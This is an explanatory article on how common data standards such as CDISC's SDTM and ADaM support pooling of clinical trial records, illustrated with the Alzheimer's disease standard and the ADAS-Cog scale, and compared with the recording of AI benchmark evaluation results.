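# Common data standards and the pooling of results in medicine and AI evaluation

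## What does it take to pool results from different studies?

Pooling means analysing the records of several studies as one dataset. Medical researchers pool clinical trials, in which investigators give people a treatment and measure what happens. Researchers who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems have begun to pool their results. Some people in both fields think pooling depends on data standards, agreed rules about which facts to record, what to call them and how to arrange them. Hufstedler, Roell and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating data standards in public health*, call standardisation "a fundamental cornerstone" of their field and say it plays a pivotal role in pooling.

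Regulators rely mostly on trials that randomly assign each participant to the drug being tested or to a control, such as a placebo (a dummy treatment). The sponsor, usually a drug company, is responsible for the trial and writes a protocol beforehand that sets out who may take part, what the investigators will measure and when. Outcomes are the measurements that show whether the drug works. An adverse event is any harm to a participant's health during the trial, whether or not the drug caused it. The sponsor then sends the records to a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell the drug.

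A single trial is too small to answer some questions. Sponsors enroll enough patients in late-stage trials to show that a drug works, but often far too few to detect a rare harm. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives the drug to 300 people has about a 26% chance of including at least one case, while ten such trials together have about a 95% chance. The FDA's guidance *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) gives small samples as the general reason to pool. Pooled records also let researchers compare groups of patients, such as by age or sex, that were too small in each trial. Pooling can also help researchers check an alarming result that may be due to chance, though the FDA warns against dismissing a finding from one well-designed trial just because pooling makes the effect look smaller.

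Pooling data can help researchers design trials as well as study safety. *Public-private partnerships as driving forces in the quest for innovative medicines* (Goldman, Compton and Mittleman, 2013) describes a European project, Newmeds, that analysed data on more than 20,000 schizophrenia patients from five drug companies and the US National Institute of Mental Health. The project produced evidence that trials for the disease could be shorter and enrol fewer people.

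### Published averages and individual records

Meta-analysis statistically combines results from several studies. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing the Overall Result and Interaction in Aggregate Data Meta-Analysis*, define two kinds. An aggregate-data meta-analysis combines each study's grouped figures, while an individual-patient-data meta-analysis combines the records of individual patients. Here, "pooling" refers only to the second kind.

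Aggregate data are easy to get. The researcher takes one average effect from each published trial, such as a difference in means or a ratio of risks, and combines them into an estimate with a narrower margin of error than any single trial had. But *Exercise therapy for chronic low back pain*, a protocol for pooling trials of back-pain treatment, points out that published averages have little power to show which patients respond. They are also prone to ecological bias, the mistake of reading a pattern among group averages as a pattern among people. For example, trials with older participants might report larger effects because their clinics were better, even if age made no difference within any trial.

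Sometimes published figures cannot be combined. Doctors give magnesium sulphate to some women who are about to give birth early, in the hope of protecting the baby's brain, and several trials have tested the practice. According to *Antenatal magnesium individual participant data international collaboration*, a 2012 plan for a pooled analysis, those trials defined outcomes differently and did not all publish the same combined outcomes. Very few had split the women into similar subgroups, for example by length of pregnancy, so those results could not be pooled. The planners wanted to ask the trial teams for each participant's record rather than run another trial.

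Individual records help here because the analyst can apply one definition to everybody after the data have been collected. The protocol *Eating disorders in weight-related therapy (EDIT)* lists this among the method's benefits, along with access to outcomes that the original teams never published. The drawbacks are considerable, and *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 5* mentions the difficulty of obtaining the records, the negotiation over who gets credit, and the extra resources needed. It also notes that the pooled file must keep a label showing which trial each record came from. People in the same trial share clinics, staff and local habits, so their results are correlated, and an analyst who ignores the labels will get the uncertainty wrong.

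### Two invented trials of a painkiller

Suppose two teams test the same painkiller and both report a "pain score". Team A gives the drug to 100 people and team B to 300. In trial A, pain falls by 2 points more on the drug than on placebo. In trial B it falls by 12 points more. Weighting each trial by its number of patients, which is cruder than what statisticians really do, gives

(100 × 2 + 300 × 12) / 400 = 9.5 points.

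The figure is meaningless because team A used a scale from 0 to 10 and team B used a scale from 0 to 100. Anyone who knows both scales can correct it without a shared standard by dividing B's result by ten before averaging, which gives (100 × 2 + 300 × 1.2) / 400 = 1.4 points on the 0-to-10 scale.

Both teams also report that patients on the drug "responded", 60 of 100 in trial A and 120 of 300 in trial B. But team A counted anyone whose pain fell by at least 30%, and team B required 50%. The published totals can't be converted to the same threshold, but an analyst with the individual records can recount trial B at 30%. If the recount finds 165 responders, the pooled figure is 225 of 400, or 56%.

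The two teams also measured pain at different times. Team A asked patients about their pain in the clinic an hour after a dose, when the drug was near its peak. Team B's patients filled in a diary at home just before the next dose was due, when the effect had faded. Individual records don't help here, because nobody can work out from team B's diaries what those patients would have said six hours earlier.

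### Five layers of difference

The painkiller trials differ at several levels, which are worth separating because a data standard handles each one differently.

| Layer | In the painkiller trials | What a data standard does |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring procedure | Clinic, one hour after a dose, or home diary before the next dose | Records it, if there is a field for it and someone fills it in |
| Definition of each variable | 0–10 or 0–100; "responded" at 30% or 50% | Fixes names, codes and some definitions |
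| Arrangement of the data | One row per patient or one row per visit | Fixes it |
| File format | Spreadsheet or database export | Fixes it, or names the accepted formats |
| What is reported | Every score or only the average | Can make a field compulsory; cannot restore what nobody wrote down |

The Clinical Data Interchange Standards Consortium (CDISC) is the main author of such standards for trials. The National Cancer Institute's *CDISC Terminology* describes it as an open, non-profit organisation. It grew out of informal meetings of data scientists and statisticians in the 1990s. CDISC wrote some of its disease-specific guides with the Critical Path Institute (C-Path), a non-profit that brings drug companies, academics, regulators and patient groups together to share data and methods. C-Path began in 2005 and came out of an FDA programme to modernise drug development.

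The FDA's *CDER Data Standards Program* defines a data standard as a set of rules on how data "should be structured, defined, formatted, or exchanged between computer systems". This definition leaves out the measuring procedure, but the same page also mentions standards for how staff collect blood pressure, so the term can be used more broadly. People inside CDISC use it more narrowly. In *Clinical data standards and the new world of research science, technology*, Bobbitt, LeRoy and colleagues (2019) write that CDISC's rules guide how to collect data "but not what data ought to be collected". A discussion guide from Duke University (2019) likewise notes that the FDA's study data standards do not define how scientists should conduct their research.

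Two trials can follow the same data standard and still measure blood pressure differently. The Study Data Tabulation Model (SDTM) is the CDISC standard for arranging collected trial data in tables. A field-by-field map of CDISC's vital-signs data, published by the health-records standards body HL7, shows that SDTM requires the name of the test. The patient's position and the place on the body where the nurse took the reading are only "permissible". One trial could take every reading with the patient standing and another with the patient lying down, and both could submit correctly formatted files. If both teams filled in the position, a later analyst would see the problem. If they left it blank, the readings would look comparable and the analyst would have no way to know that the positions differed.

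A standard only partly controls even how adverse events are defined. Investigators describe them in their own words, and coders then match each description to a term in a shared dictionary. The FDA's 2005 guidance recommends using one dictionary throughout a drug's development, preferably in a single version, but it also describes problems that can arise even when every record uses an approved term. A coder might file "facial edema", a swelling that suggests an allergic reaction, under plain "edema", or put suicidal thoughts under "emotional lability". Splitting related events can also hide a problem. If swollen feet, peripheral swelling and general swelling are coded separately, each count may look harmless even though the drug is making patients retain fluid.

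### The same layers in an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation tests a model, such as a large language model, which produces text in reply to text. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring them. The score is often the share of items the model gets right. A harness is software that presents the items to the model, collects and scores its answers, and records the settings, outputs and scores of each run in a file called the evaluation log. For jobs that take many steps, such as fixing a bug in a program, the model also works inside a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools and continue from one step to the next.

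The vocabulary of AI evaluation is not settled. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses "evaluation" for a set of tasks and notes in a footnote that others call this a benchmark. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finds a similar ambiguity in "accuracy", since evaluators may use one percentage to describe either how well a model does on the fixed items of a benchmark or how well it would do on the larger population of questions like them. These are different quantities with different margins of error.

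An overall benchmark score is like a trial's published average, and a model's result on a single item is like one patient's record. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) builds this division into its schema, a machine-checkable description of a data file's required and optional fields. One file holds the aggregate scores, and an optional companion file holds the prompt, answer and score for each item.

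They also supply a real counterpart to the two pain scales. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The evaluator adds up the model's prediction error over the whole text, L, divides it by the length of the text, N, and takes the exponential, e^(L/N). Some evaluation scripts measure length in tokens, the word fragments that models read, and others in words. For the model Llama-2-7B, the same total error gives a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. The pain scores could be converted by dividing by ten, but no single constant converts one perplexity to the other, because the number of tokens per word varies. The two Llama figures imply about 1.28 tokens per word, while the figures for another model, OPT-6.7B (10.86 and 12.29), imply about 1.05. To convert a published figure, a researcher needs the token and word counts for that model and text.

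The records lack much of what a researcher would need. Batzner and colleagues found results in 31 formats. Averaged across formats with equal weight, only 23% of records stated the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. They describe their schema as a translation layer above the harnesses. It has a field for the temperature but does not prescribe a value, just as SDTM has a field for the patient's position but does not prescribe one.

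AI evaluation differs from medicine because a benchmark fixes part of the procedure. Every model faces the same items, which is a little like enrolling the same patients in every trial. The prompt wording, settings and scaffold can still vary, and evaluators sometimes want them to. The International Network advises them always to keep scoring comparable, but to let prompts and settings vary when the aim is to measure each model's best performance, because a poorly suited prompt gives little evidence of a model's abilities. Agreement on such matters is recent. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

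### Necessary, sufficient, or neither

The belief that pooling depends on common standards contains two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that a common standard is necessary, meaning that nobody can soundly pool studies that lack one. A single sound pooled analysis of such studies would refute this. The second is that a common standard is sufficient, meaning that studies can be pooled whenever they share one. Two studies that follow the same standard but cannot sensibly be combined would refute this.

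Records from different studies must be in one form before a computer can analyse them together. Researchers can convert each dataset after the studies are over, which is called harmonisation. A stronger claim, which needs testing, is that the studies must already have followed a common standard. Hufstedler and colleagues report that harmonising after the fact often takes several years before researchers can publish, and they say that standards simplify the job. This suggests that standards make pooling easier, which is a weaker claim than that pooling is impossible without them. But if the conversion would take four years and nobody will pay for it, the analysis does not happen.

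The FDA's guidance on when to pool trials suggests that a common data standard is not enough, since two datasets could follow every CDISC rule and fail all of the guidance's tests. The agency asks sponsors to confirm that the trials had "reasonably similar" designs and ways of measuring, and used similar methods to look for harms. The patients should also be alike in whatever might affect the harm in question, such as dose or length of treatment. The guidance would generally leave out the earliest trials, which are short and often enrol healthy volunteers, because including people who had little chance of suffering the harm makes a drug look safer than it is. Where trials disagree sharply about a harm, the agency wants to see the range of results instead of one pooled number.

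## How do the CDISC standards record a clinical trial?

CDISC publishes separate standards for the stages between a measurement in the clinic and the statistical analysis. When a nurse takes a participant's blood pressure, the reading first goes on a case report form, the paper or electronic form on which a trial collects its data. Clinical Data Acquisition Standards Harmonization (CDASH) covers the design of that form. Programmers then copy the reading into a table of collected data that follows SDTM. Statisticians work from further tables that follow the Analysis Data Model (ADaM) and add calculated values, such as how far the pressure has fallen since treatment began. Define-XML is the standard for a file that describes these tables and their columns.

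### The form

CDASH has a name for each box on the form, and the names for vital signs start with VS. VSORRES is the result as the nurse wrote it, VSORRESU is its unit, VSDAT and VSTIM are the date and time, and VSPOS is the participant's position. As HL7's map shows, CDISC highly recommends a box for the result. It recommends the unit, date, time and position less strongly, depending on the trial, and treats the place on the body as optional.

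Some teams design their own forms and convert the data later, and some answers then don't fit the standard. *A CDISC Implementation Maturity Model* (Kamble, 2026) describes how an academic research group converted a 2017 trial that had not been designed with CDISC in mind. The group put free-text answers that it could not match to a standard variable in a table for general comments, where a person can read them but a program can do little with them.

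Sponsors also send regulators a blank copy of the form with the matching SDTM variable beside each box. In its *Study Data Technical Conformance Guide* (2025), the FDA asks sponsors to write "NOT SUBMITTED" beside any box whose data they collected but are not sending, and to explain the omission. Reviewers can then see what is missing, which they could not tell from the data tables alone.

### Interventions, events and findings

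SDTM has three general classes of observation. Interventions are what participants take or undergo, such as doses of the study drug. Events are things that happen to them, such as a fall or leaving the trial early. Findings are the results of tests, examinations and questions.

Each class contains several domains, which are tables for one kind of data. A domain has a two-letter code, and most of its variable names begin with that code:

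| Domain | Class | What one row holds |
|---|---|---|
| EX, exposure | Intervention | A dose, or a period on a constant dose, of the study drug |
| CM, concomitant medications | Intervention | Another medicine the participant took |
| AE, adverse events | Event | One adverse event |
| VS, vital signs | Finding | One result, such as a systolic blood pressure |
| LB, laboratory tests | Finding | One laboratory result |
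| QS, questionnaires | Finding | The answer to one question |
| DM, demographics | Outside the three classes | One participant, with age, sex and treatment group |

The rest of a variable's name usually means the same thing in every domain of a class. VSORRES is the original result of a vital sign and LBORRES is the original result of a laboratory test, so a programmer who knows one findings table can read the others.

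The variable USUBJID, the unique subject identifier, connects the tables. A participant should keep the same USUBJID in every table and in every study of the product. Otherwise, an analyst who pools a trial with its follow-up study would count one person as two. The FDA reports that sponsors often get this wrong. In some submissions, otherwise identical identifiers had extra zeros in certain tables, so a computer could not match "17" with "0017". Sponsors often have to resubmit their data because of such mistakes.

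CDISC classifies SDTM's variables as required, expected or permissible. A required variable must have a value in every row. An expected variable must have a column, but some cells may be empty. A sponsor may omit a permissible variable. The result of a vital sign is expected rather than required because a planned reading may not take place, in which case the variable VSSTAT contains "NOT DONE".

The FDA wants sponsors to submit all the variables that a trial collected, whatever their grade, so a sponsor that recorded each participant's position should send it even though it is only permissible. The agency also complains that sponsors frequently mark an adverse event as serious without saying why, such as a death or a hospital stay, even when the investigators recorded the reason on the form.

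### Controlled terminology

Two tables with the same columns would still be hard to combine if one used "SBP" for systolic blood pressure and the other used "systolic". CDISC therefore publishes controlled terminology, which consists of lists of permitted terms with definitions and codes. In the vital signs list, SYSBP is the short code for "Systolic Blood Pressure" and DIABP is the code for the diastolic reading. Other organisations maintain the dictionaries for adverse events and medicines.

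The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) hosts CDISC's lists of terms and publishes regular, dated releases, which can remove terms as well as add them. NCI's *Define-XML Terminology Changes* (2026), the change log for the 27 March release, records the removal of "ADaMIG-NCA" from a list of standards because it duplicated information held elsewhere. Users now have to write "ADaMIG". A file from before that date and one from after it could therefore use different terms for the same thing, and both would be correct for their release.

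The FDA expects a sponsor to start each study with the latest version of a dictionary, so a drug's trials often use several versions. Before pooling adverse events from these trials, the sponsor should code them all in the same version. If no term on a list fits an observation, the sponsor can ask the organisation that maintains the list to add one, or use "OTHER" and explain why. The FDA discourages "OTHER" when a suitable term exists. A pooled count of "OTHER" could mix quite different observations.

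CDISC sometimes loosens a list of allowed values. *SDTMIG v4.0* (Kelly, 2026) describes the next edition of the SDTM Implementation Guide, the manual that sets out the domains and their variables. Earlier editions tied the race variable to five mainly US categories. The new edition tells sponsors to follow the regulator that will receive the data, because concepts of race differ between countries. This makes the records fit local rules better, but researchers who pool trials from several countries will have more categories to reconcile.

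### One blood pressure table from two trials

Studies name and store blood pressure in different ways. A programming example from pharmaverse, a collection of open-source software for trial data, starts with a column called SYS_BP. An Australian study of ageing used the name systolicBP, and *Semantic enrichment of longitudinal clinical study data using the CDISC standards* (Leroux and Lefort, 2015) linked that name to the matching CDISC concept.

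Suppose two trials, BP101 and BP202, test the same blood pressure drug. BP101 stores one row per visit, with the systolic reading in the column SYS_BP and the diastolic reading in DIA_BP, both in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). BP202 stores both readings from a visit as text in a single column, in kilopascals (kPa), for example "20.0/12.0".

SDTM needs one row per result. BP101's programmer turns each visit into two rows, one with the test code SYSBP and one with DIABP. BP202's programmer has to split the text at the slash first. Both keep the original number in VSORRES and its unit in VSORRESU, and put a standardised number in VSSTRESN and its unit in VSSTRESU. BP202 converts its readings to mmHg:

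20.0 kPa × 7.5006 = 150 mmHg.

Here are the systolic rows for one participant from each trial, before treatment and eight weeks later. The diastolic readings are in rows 2 and 4.

| USUBJID | VSSEQ | VSTESTCD | VSORRES | VSORRESU | VSSTRESN | VSSTRESU | VSPOS | VSDTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP101-001 | 1 | SYSBP | 152 | mmHg | 152 | mmHg | SITTING | 2025-02-03T09:10 |
| BP101-001 | 3 | SYSBP | 140 | mmHg | 140 | mmHg | SITTING | 2025-03-31T09:25 |
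| BP202-017 | 1 | SYSBP | 20.0 | kPa | 150 | mmHg | | 2025-04-10 |
| BP202-017 | 3 | SYSBP | 18.8 | kPa | 141 | mmHg | | 2025-06-05 |

VSSEQ numbers each participant's rows. VSDTC combines the date and time from the form in an international format that also accepts a date alone. BP202's form had no box for the time or the participant's position, so the converted data can't include either.

SDTM lets the sponsor choose the standard unit for blood pressure. BP202's sponsor could have kept kilopascals in VSSTRESN and still followed the standard. Anyone pooling the trials would then have had to convert the readings, but could have seen the need to from the unit column.

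### From the reading to the change from baseline

SDTM mostly stores each fact in one place, which makes some analyses awkward. The adverse events table, for example, has no columns for age, sex or treatment group, so an analyst must fetch them from other tables. ADaM tables repeat such facts wherever analysts need them. They may also include imputed values (estimates that fill gaps in the data), as long as the sponsor explains the method.

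The usual ADaM table for vital signs is ADVS. Its variable PARAMCD identifies the measurement, AVAL holds the value for analysis, BASE holds the participant's baseline (the value before treatment) and CHG holds the change:

CHG = AVAL − BASE.

| USUBJID | PARAMCD | AVISIT | AVAL | BASE | CHG | VSSEQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP101-001 | SYSBP | Baseline | 152 | 152 | | 1 |
| BP101-001 | SYSBP | Week 8 | 140 | 152 | −12 | 3 |
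| BP202-017 | SYSBP | Baseline | 150 | 150 | | 1 |
| BP202-017 | SYSBP | Week 8 | 141 | 150 | −9 | 3 |

The VSSEQ column lets a reviewer trace each number back to its row in the SDTM table, and from there to the form.

However, "baseline" can have more than one definition. SDTM has a flag for the last observation before the first dose, but a trial's statisticians may choose a different baseline for their analysis. Suppose the participant in BP101 also had a systolic reading of 162 at a screening visit a week earlier. If the statisticians average the two readings, the baseline becomes 157 and the change becomes −17 instead of −12. ADaM allows either method. Two trials could therefore both have a column called CHG but define the change differently, and someone pooling them would have to look up how each trial calculated its baseline.

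The Define-XML file lists every table and variable, the permitted values, the dictionary versions, and the source of each value. For BP202, it should state that VSSTRESN comes from VSORRES and give the conversion factor. A separate Define-XML file for the ADaM tables should explain how the statisticians chose the baseline. The FDA describes such a file as "arguably the most important part" of the electronic data for its reviewers, and adds that sponsors commonly include too little detail. Missing details are a bigger problem for someone pooling old trials, because the people who knew them may have left.

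### Data that fit no domain

A trial often collects something that SDTM has no variable for. If the new fact adds detail to an existing row, the sponsor puts it in a supplemental qualifier, an extra record in a separate table that points back to that row. NCI (2022) gives this example from the domain for doses as the trial collected them (EC):

| RDOMAIN | USUBJID | IDVAR | IDVARVAL | QNAM | QLABEL | QVAL |
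|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EC | 0001-101 | ECSEQ | 1 | ECITRPYN | Was Treatment Interrupted | Y |
| EC | 0001-101 | ECSEQ | 1 | ECITRPRS | Reason Interrupted | Suspected Toxicity |

The first four columns identify the original row as the one in the EC table for participant 0001-101 where ECSEQ is 1. QNAM and QLABEL name the new variable, and QVAL holds its value. The blood pressure form might produce a similar record. CDASH has an optional box for whether a doctor considers a reading clinically significant, but the vital signs table has no column for the answer, so it goes in a supplemental table called SUPPVS.

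This layout can hold almost anything, but an analyst has to turn the extra rows into columns before joining them to the main table, and QVAL stores all values as text, including numbers. According to Kelly, version 4.0 of the SDTM Implementation Guide will replace these tables with ones that give each nonstandard variable its own column. Cytel's *SDTM IG 4.0 and SDTM 3.0* (2026) reported that CDISC released the draft for public review in February 2026. In late August, the trial-services company Certara (2026) still described version 4.0 as in the pipeline.

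The new layout will make the join easier, but the variables still won't be standard. One sponsor might record an interruption as ECITRPYN, while another might use a different name or ask a slightly different question. Anyone pooling their trials must still work out by hand whether the two variables mean the same thing. It therefore matters which variables sponsors put in supplemental tables, and the FDA advises them to keep out those that support the main analyses.

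If a set of observations fits no existing domain, a sponsor can create its own, which must follow one of the three general classes. CDISC reserves two-letter codes beginning with X, Y or Z for custom domains, but sponsors don't have to use them. The FDA asks for one custom domain, LC, which has the same structure as the usual laboratory table, LB. Sponsors report laboratory results in international units in LB and repeat them in conventional US units in LC.

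CDISC eventually fills some gaps with an official domain. In many trials a committee of experts adjudicates important events, for instance by deciding whether a participant's chest pain was a heart attack. As of December 2025, the FDA's guide still said that no standard existed for recording these decisions, and the FDA asked sponsors to discuss their approach with reviewers. Version 4.0 adds a domain called Event Adjudication, in which each expert's judgement has its own rows and a flag marks the one the committee accepted. The original adverse event record is unchanged. Kelly reports that after this edition CDISC plans to pause work on new standards of this kind and focus instead on "Biomedical Concepts", which are machine-readable definitions of individual measurements and the details that belong with them.

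### What software can check

Sponsors run validation software on their tables before they submit them. The software applies conformance rules, which test whether the data follow the standard. It can find a missing required variable, a term not on the permitted list, or an adverse event for a participant who does not appear in the demographics table. It can also compare the tables with their Define-XML file.

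A rule written in ordinary English can be read in more than one way, so two programs might apply it differently. The open-source CDISC Open Rules Engine (CORE) project publishes the rules as code, along with a program that runs them. Developers of other validators can check that their results match CORE's. Kamble reports that CDISC and the FDA began a three-year research collaboration in November 2023 to add the agency's own rules to CORE.

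Regulators do not treat every broken rule as an error in the data. The FDA automatically rejects submissions for only a small set of problems and expects sponsors to explain any other unresolved problems in a written guide for reviewers. Japan's regulator suspends its review for the most serious violations until the sponsor fixes them. It suspends the review for a middle category of violations only if the sponsor has neither fixed nor explained them beforehand.

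Sponsors sometimes have to break a rule to record what happened, such as when a participant leaves a trial and later rejoins. The demographics table allows one row per person, and editions before version 4.0 allowed SUBJID, the identifier for each participation, only in that table. An adverse event record would therefore carry only the person's overall identifier, and a reviewer would have to infer from the dates which participation it belonged to. The FDA asks sponsors to add SUBJID to the other tables in such trials "even though it may cause validation errors". Version 4.0 permits this and adds a demographics table with a row for each participation.

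A dataset can also break no rules and still be wrong. In trial BP202, the protocol tells nurses to measure blood pressure before the first tablet, so the statisticians use that day's reading as the baseline. Suppose a clinic is running late and the nurse measures participant 017 two hours after the tablet. The participant's systolic pressure was 160 mmHg before the dose, but the drug has brought it down to 150 mmHg. The nurse correctly records 20.0 kPa (150 mmHg) and the date, and the statisticians use a baseline that is 10 mmHg too low.

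Every structural check passes. SYSBP is a valid code, the date is in the right format, the unit conversion is correct, CHG is 141 minus 150, and the Define-XML file describes the calculation accurately. But the table shows a fall of 9 mmHg when the true fall from the pre-treatment level was 19. If the clinic often took baseline readings late, the drug would look weaker than it is, because the late readings would lower baselines in the drug group but not in the placebo group. Pooling BP202 with BP101 would carry the error into the combined result.

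The FDA warns sponsors not to treat the conformance criteria as the only test of whether their data are adequate. Kamble proposes that a programmer, a statistician and a clinical expert also review the finished tables together to check that they preserve the meaning of the collected data. This review could reveal that a programmer had swapped the systolic and diastolic readings. It would probably miss the late measurement, because the form had no box for the time. To find that error, someone would have to compare the clinic's own notes with the time of the first dose.

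## What did the Alzheimer's data standard have to settle?

The general SDTM tables cover what almost every trial records, such as doses, adverse events and blood pressure. They did not originally cover the tests that show whether a drug works against a particular disease. CDISC covers those tests in therapeutic-area standards, which are user guides for recording the measurements specific to one disease. The first, published in 2011, was for Alzheimer's disease.

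CDISC wrote the Alzheimer's standard with the Coalition Against Major Diseases, a consortium of drug companies, patient groups, academics and government agencies. C-Path formed the coalition in 2008 and, according to Arneric (2018), renamed it Critical Path for Alzheimer's Disease ten years later. *Accelerating drug development for Alzheimer's disease through the use of data standards*, by Neville, Kopko and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the work. Several of them worked for C-Path or CDISC, so they are describing their own project.

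### The database came first

The coalition wanted to pool records from completed Alzheimer's trials, mainly those of patients who had taken a placebo. Such records show how the disease progresses without the drug being tested, but companies usually put them into storage when a trial failed. Each company also had its own format. In *New AD Data Standard*, an article on the Alzheimer's research news site Alzforum, Bron Kisler of CDISC recalls that the coalition was already compiling its database when it asked CDISC to help create a common standard.

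The coalition released the database on 11 June 2010. According to Critical Path Institute's *Coalition Against Major Diseases Introduces the First Combined Pharmaceutical Trial Data* (2010), it held records of more than 4,000 patients from 11 trials. Those figures were slightly too high. Alzforum's *DC* (2010), a series of reports from that December, reported 3,600 patients from nine trials, with a tenth trial in transfer and another still to come. Version 1.0 of the guide appeared more than a year after the database. The file linked in Compton's *Coalition Against Major Diseases (CAMD) Alzheimer's Clinical Trial Database* is dated 23 September 2011, and the Critical Path Institute and CDISC announced the guide on 19 October.

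Neville and colleagues credit version 1.0 of the standard with making the database possible, but the database seems to have come first. The companies probably worked from a draft. Alzforum reported in December 2010 that CDISC had helped the coalition develop the standard and that scientists at each company had then mapped their own data to it, matching each item in the old data to a name and place in the new format. CDISC planned to publish the standard for comment the following month. Applied Clinical Trials' *Critical Path Institute and CDISC Announce Release of Data Standard for Alzheimer's* (2011) also describes the finished guide as a formal version of the elements already in the database.

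This history counts against the claim that trials must follow a common standard before anyone can pool them. The companies had collected their data in different formats and settled on a shared one while they were pooling. The Institute of Medicine's *Sharing Clinical Research Data* (2013), a workshop summary, reports that removing identifying details and converting the data took nine months. By then the database covered 6,100 patients from 22 trials. Nine months is far less than the several years that Hufstedler and colleagues say harmonisation commonly takes, though the companies contributed a good deal of staff time.

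### From a list of concepts to a set of codes

The coalition's scientists began by listing the clinical concepts that an Alzheimer's trial measures or needs information about, such as a memory score or a gene variant. They compared this list with the data dictionaries of the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), an observational study that started in 2004. A data dictionary lists and defines a study's variables. ADNI was a useful model because all its sites had agreed at the start to collect data in the same way.

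For version 2.0, the team removed duplicates, irrelevant items and anything CDISC already covered, which left 49 tables of data elements. It sorted these into brain imaging, spinal fluid tests and clinical assessments.

Clinical scientists and data modellers then drew concept maps, diagrams that trace how a measurement is made and which records it should produce. The map for spinal fluid, which is tested for tau, a protein linked to Alzheimer's, begins with the needle in the patient's lower back, follows the sample into a tube and a freezer, and ends with the laboratory result. Each step can change the measured tau level, so each needs to be recorded, and labels on the map show which SDTM domain should hold the record. The maps also let the two groups check that they meant the same thing before anyone chose variable names.

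Some concepts had no place in SDTM, so version 1.0 needed several new domains as well as new controlled terms. One example is the gene APOE, which everyone has two copies of. One variant, E4, raises the risk of Alzheimer's. A study might record a person's variants together as "E3/E4" or in two columns. The guide uses one row for each copy.

CDISC also had to settle copyright questions, because other organisations own some of the most widely used dementia scales. It arranged for licence holders to get its specifications for the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) through the owner's website. It had also written specifications for the Clinical Dementia Rating, but was still negotiating with that scale's owner over how to publish them when Neville and colleagues wrote their account.

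Experts reviewed the draft first, and the development team answered every comment. The draft then went to CDISC's Standards Review Council, to the public and back to the council. Version 2.0 took more than a year to go through this process. Neville and colleagues date that version to 2013, although CDISC's *CFAST Develops Processes to Accelerate Understanding of Alzheimer's disease and Asthma* announced it on 29 January 2014. Version 2.0 added ten clinical scales, brain imaging and more detail on handling spinal fluid, partly because companies had begun to run trials in people at earlier stages of the disease.

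Neither version covered CDASH or ADaM, so the guide did not specify which questions to include on the form or how statisticians should calculate a change from baseline.

### One scale on seven forms

Some differences between trials can be resolved just by relabelling the data. At the Institute of Medicine workshop, Rebecca Kush, then head of CDISC, described the various codes that trials used for male and female.

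The main outcome was harder to standardize. The trials all used the Alzheimer's Disease Assessment Scale–Cognitive subscale (ADAS-Cog), a set of short tests and ratings on which a higher total means worse thinking. The participant tries to remember ten words, names objects and fingers, follows commands, copies shapes and prepares a letter for posting. The tester also rates the participant's speech and comprehension. The scale was so widely used that researchers assumed it was the same everywhere.

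Neville and colleagues compared the case report forms of seven sponsors and found that it was not. This table gives each item's position on each form:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word recall | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Commands | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Copying shapes | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Delayed word recall | 4 | 3 | – | 4 | 4 | – | – |
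| Naming objects and fingers | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Preparing a letter | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Orientation (date, place and so on) | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Word recognition | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Remembering instructions | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 11 |
| Comprehension | 10 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Word-finding difficulty | 11 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
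| Spoken language | 12 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Concentration | – | 13 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 12 | – |
| Number cancellation | 13 | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Four forms had 13 items, two had 12 and one had 11. The 13-item forms did not all have the same items. Sponsor 1 tested number cancellation (crossing out target numbers on a page), where sponsors 2, 4 and 5 rated concentration. Sponsor 4 also wrote "difficulty with spontaneous speech" where the others had "word-finding difficulty", apparently for the same item.

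These differences make total scores misleading. Suppose a participant scores 25 points on the 11 items that all the forms share, 7 on delayed recall and 2 on concentration. The same participant would total 34 on sponsor 2's form, 27 on sponsor 3's and 25 on sponsor 7's. The coalition had the score for every item, so an analyst could add up only the 11 shared items and get 25 on every form.

To align the items, the developers needed one code for each. CDISC (2012) lists codes for 15 tests, drawn from all the ADAS-Cog items on the trial forms it reviewed and on ADNI's form. The code for naming objects and fingers is ADCOF, whether the item came second or fifth. Further codes identify the parts of each test. For example, ADCOFF01 records whether the participant could name the thumb. Neville and colleagues report that the converted data align all 11 common items and still indicate how each trial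 originally presented them.

CDISC later created another set of codes for a version of the scale dated 30 June 2015, listed in CISMeF's catalogue of medical terms as *CDISC Functional Test Alzheimer's Disease Assessment Scale-Cognitive Date 30th June 2015 Version*. Someone who adds a newer trial to the pool may therefore have to match two sets of CDISC codes for one scale.

### What the remapping could not repair

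Sponsors 3, 6 and 7 had no delayed recall test on their forms, so their participants cannot contribute to a pooled analysis of it.

Neville and colleagues found another problem, which was that trials had used different word lists. Some words are easier to remember than others, so participants in a trial with an easier list would seem less impaired, and renaming the column would not change that. To look for this effect, an analyst would need to know which list each participant saw.

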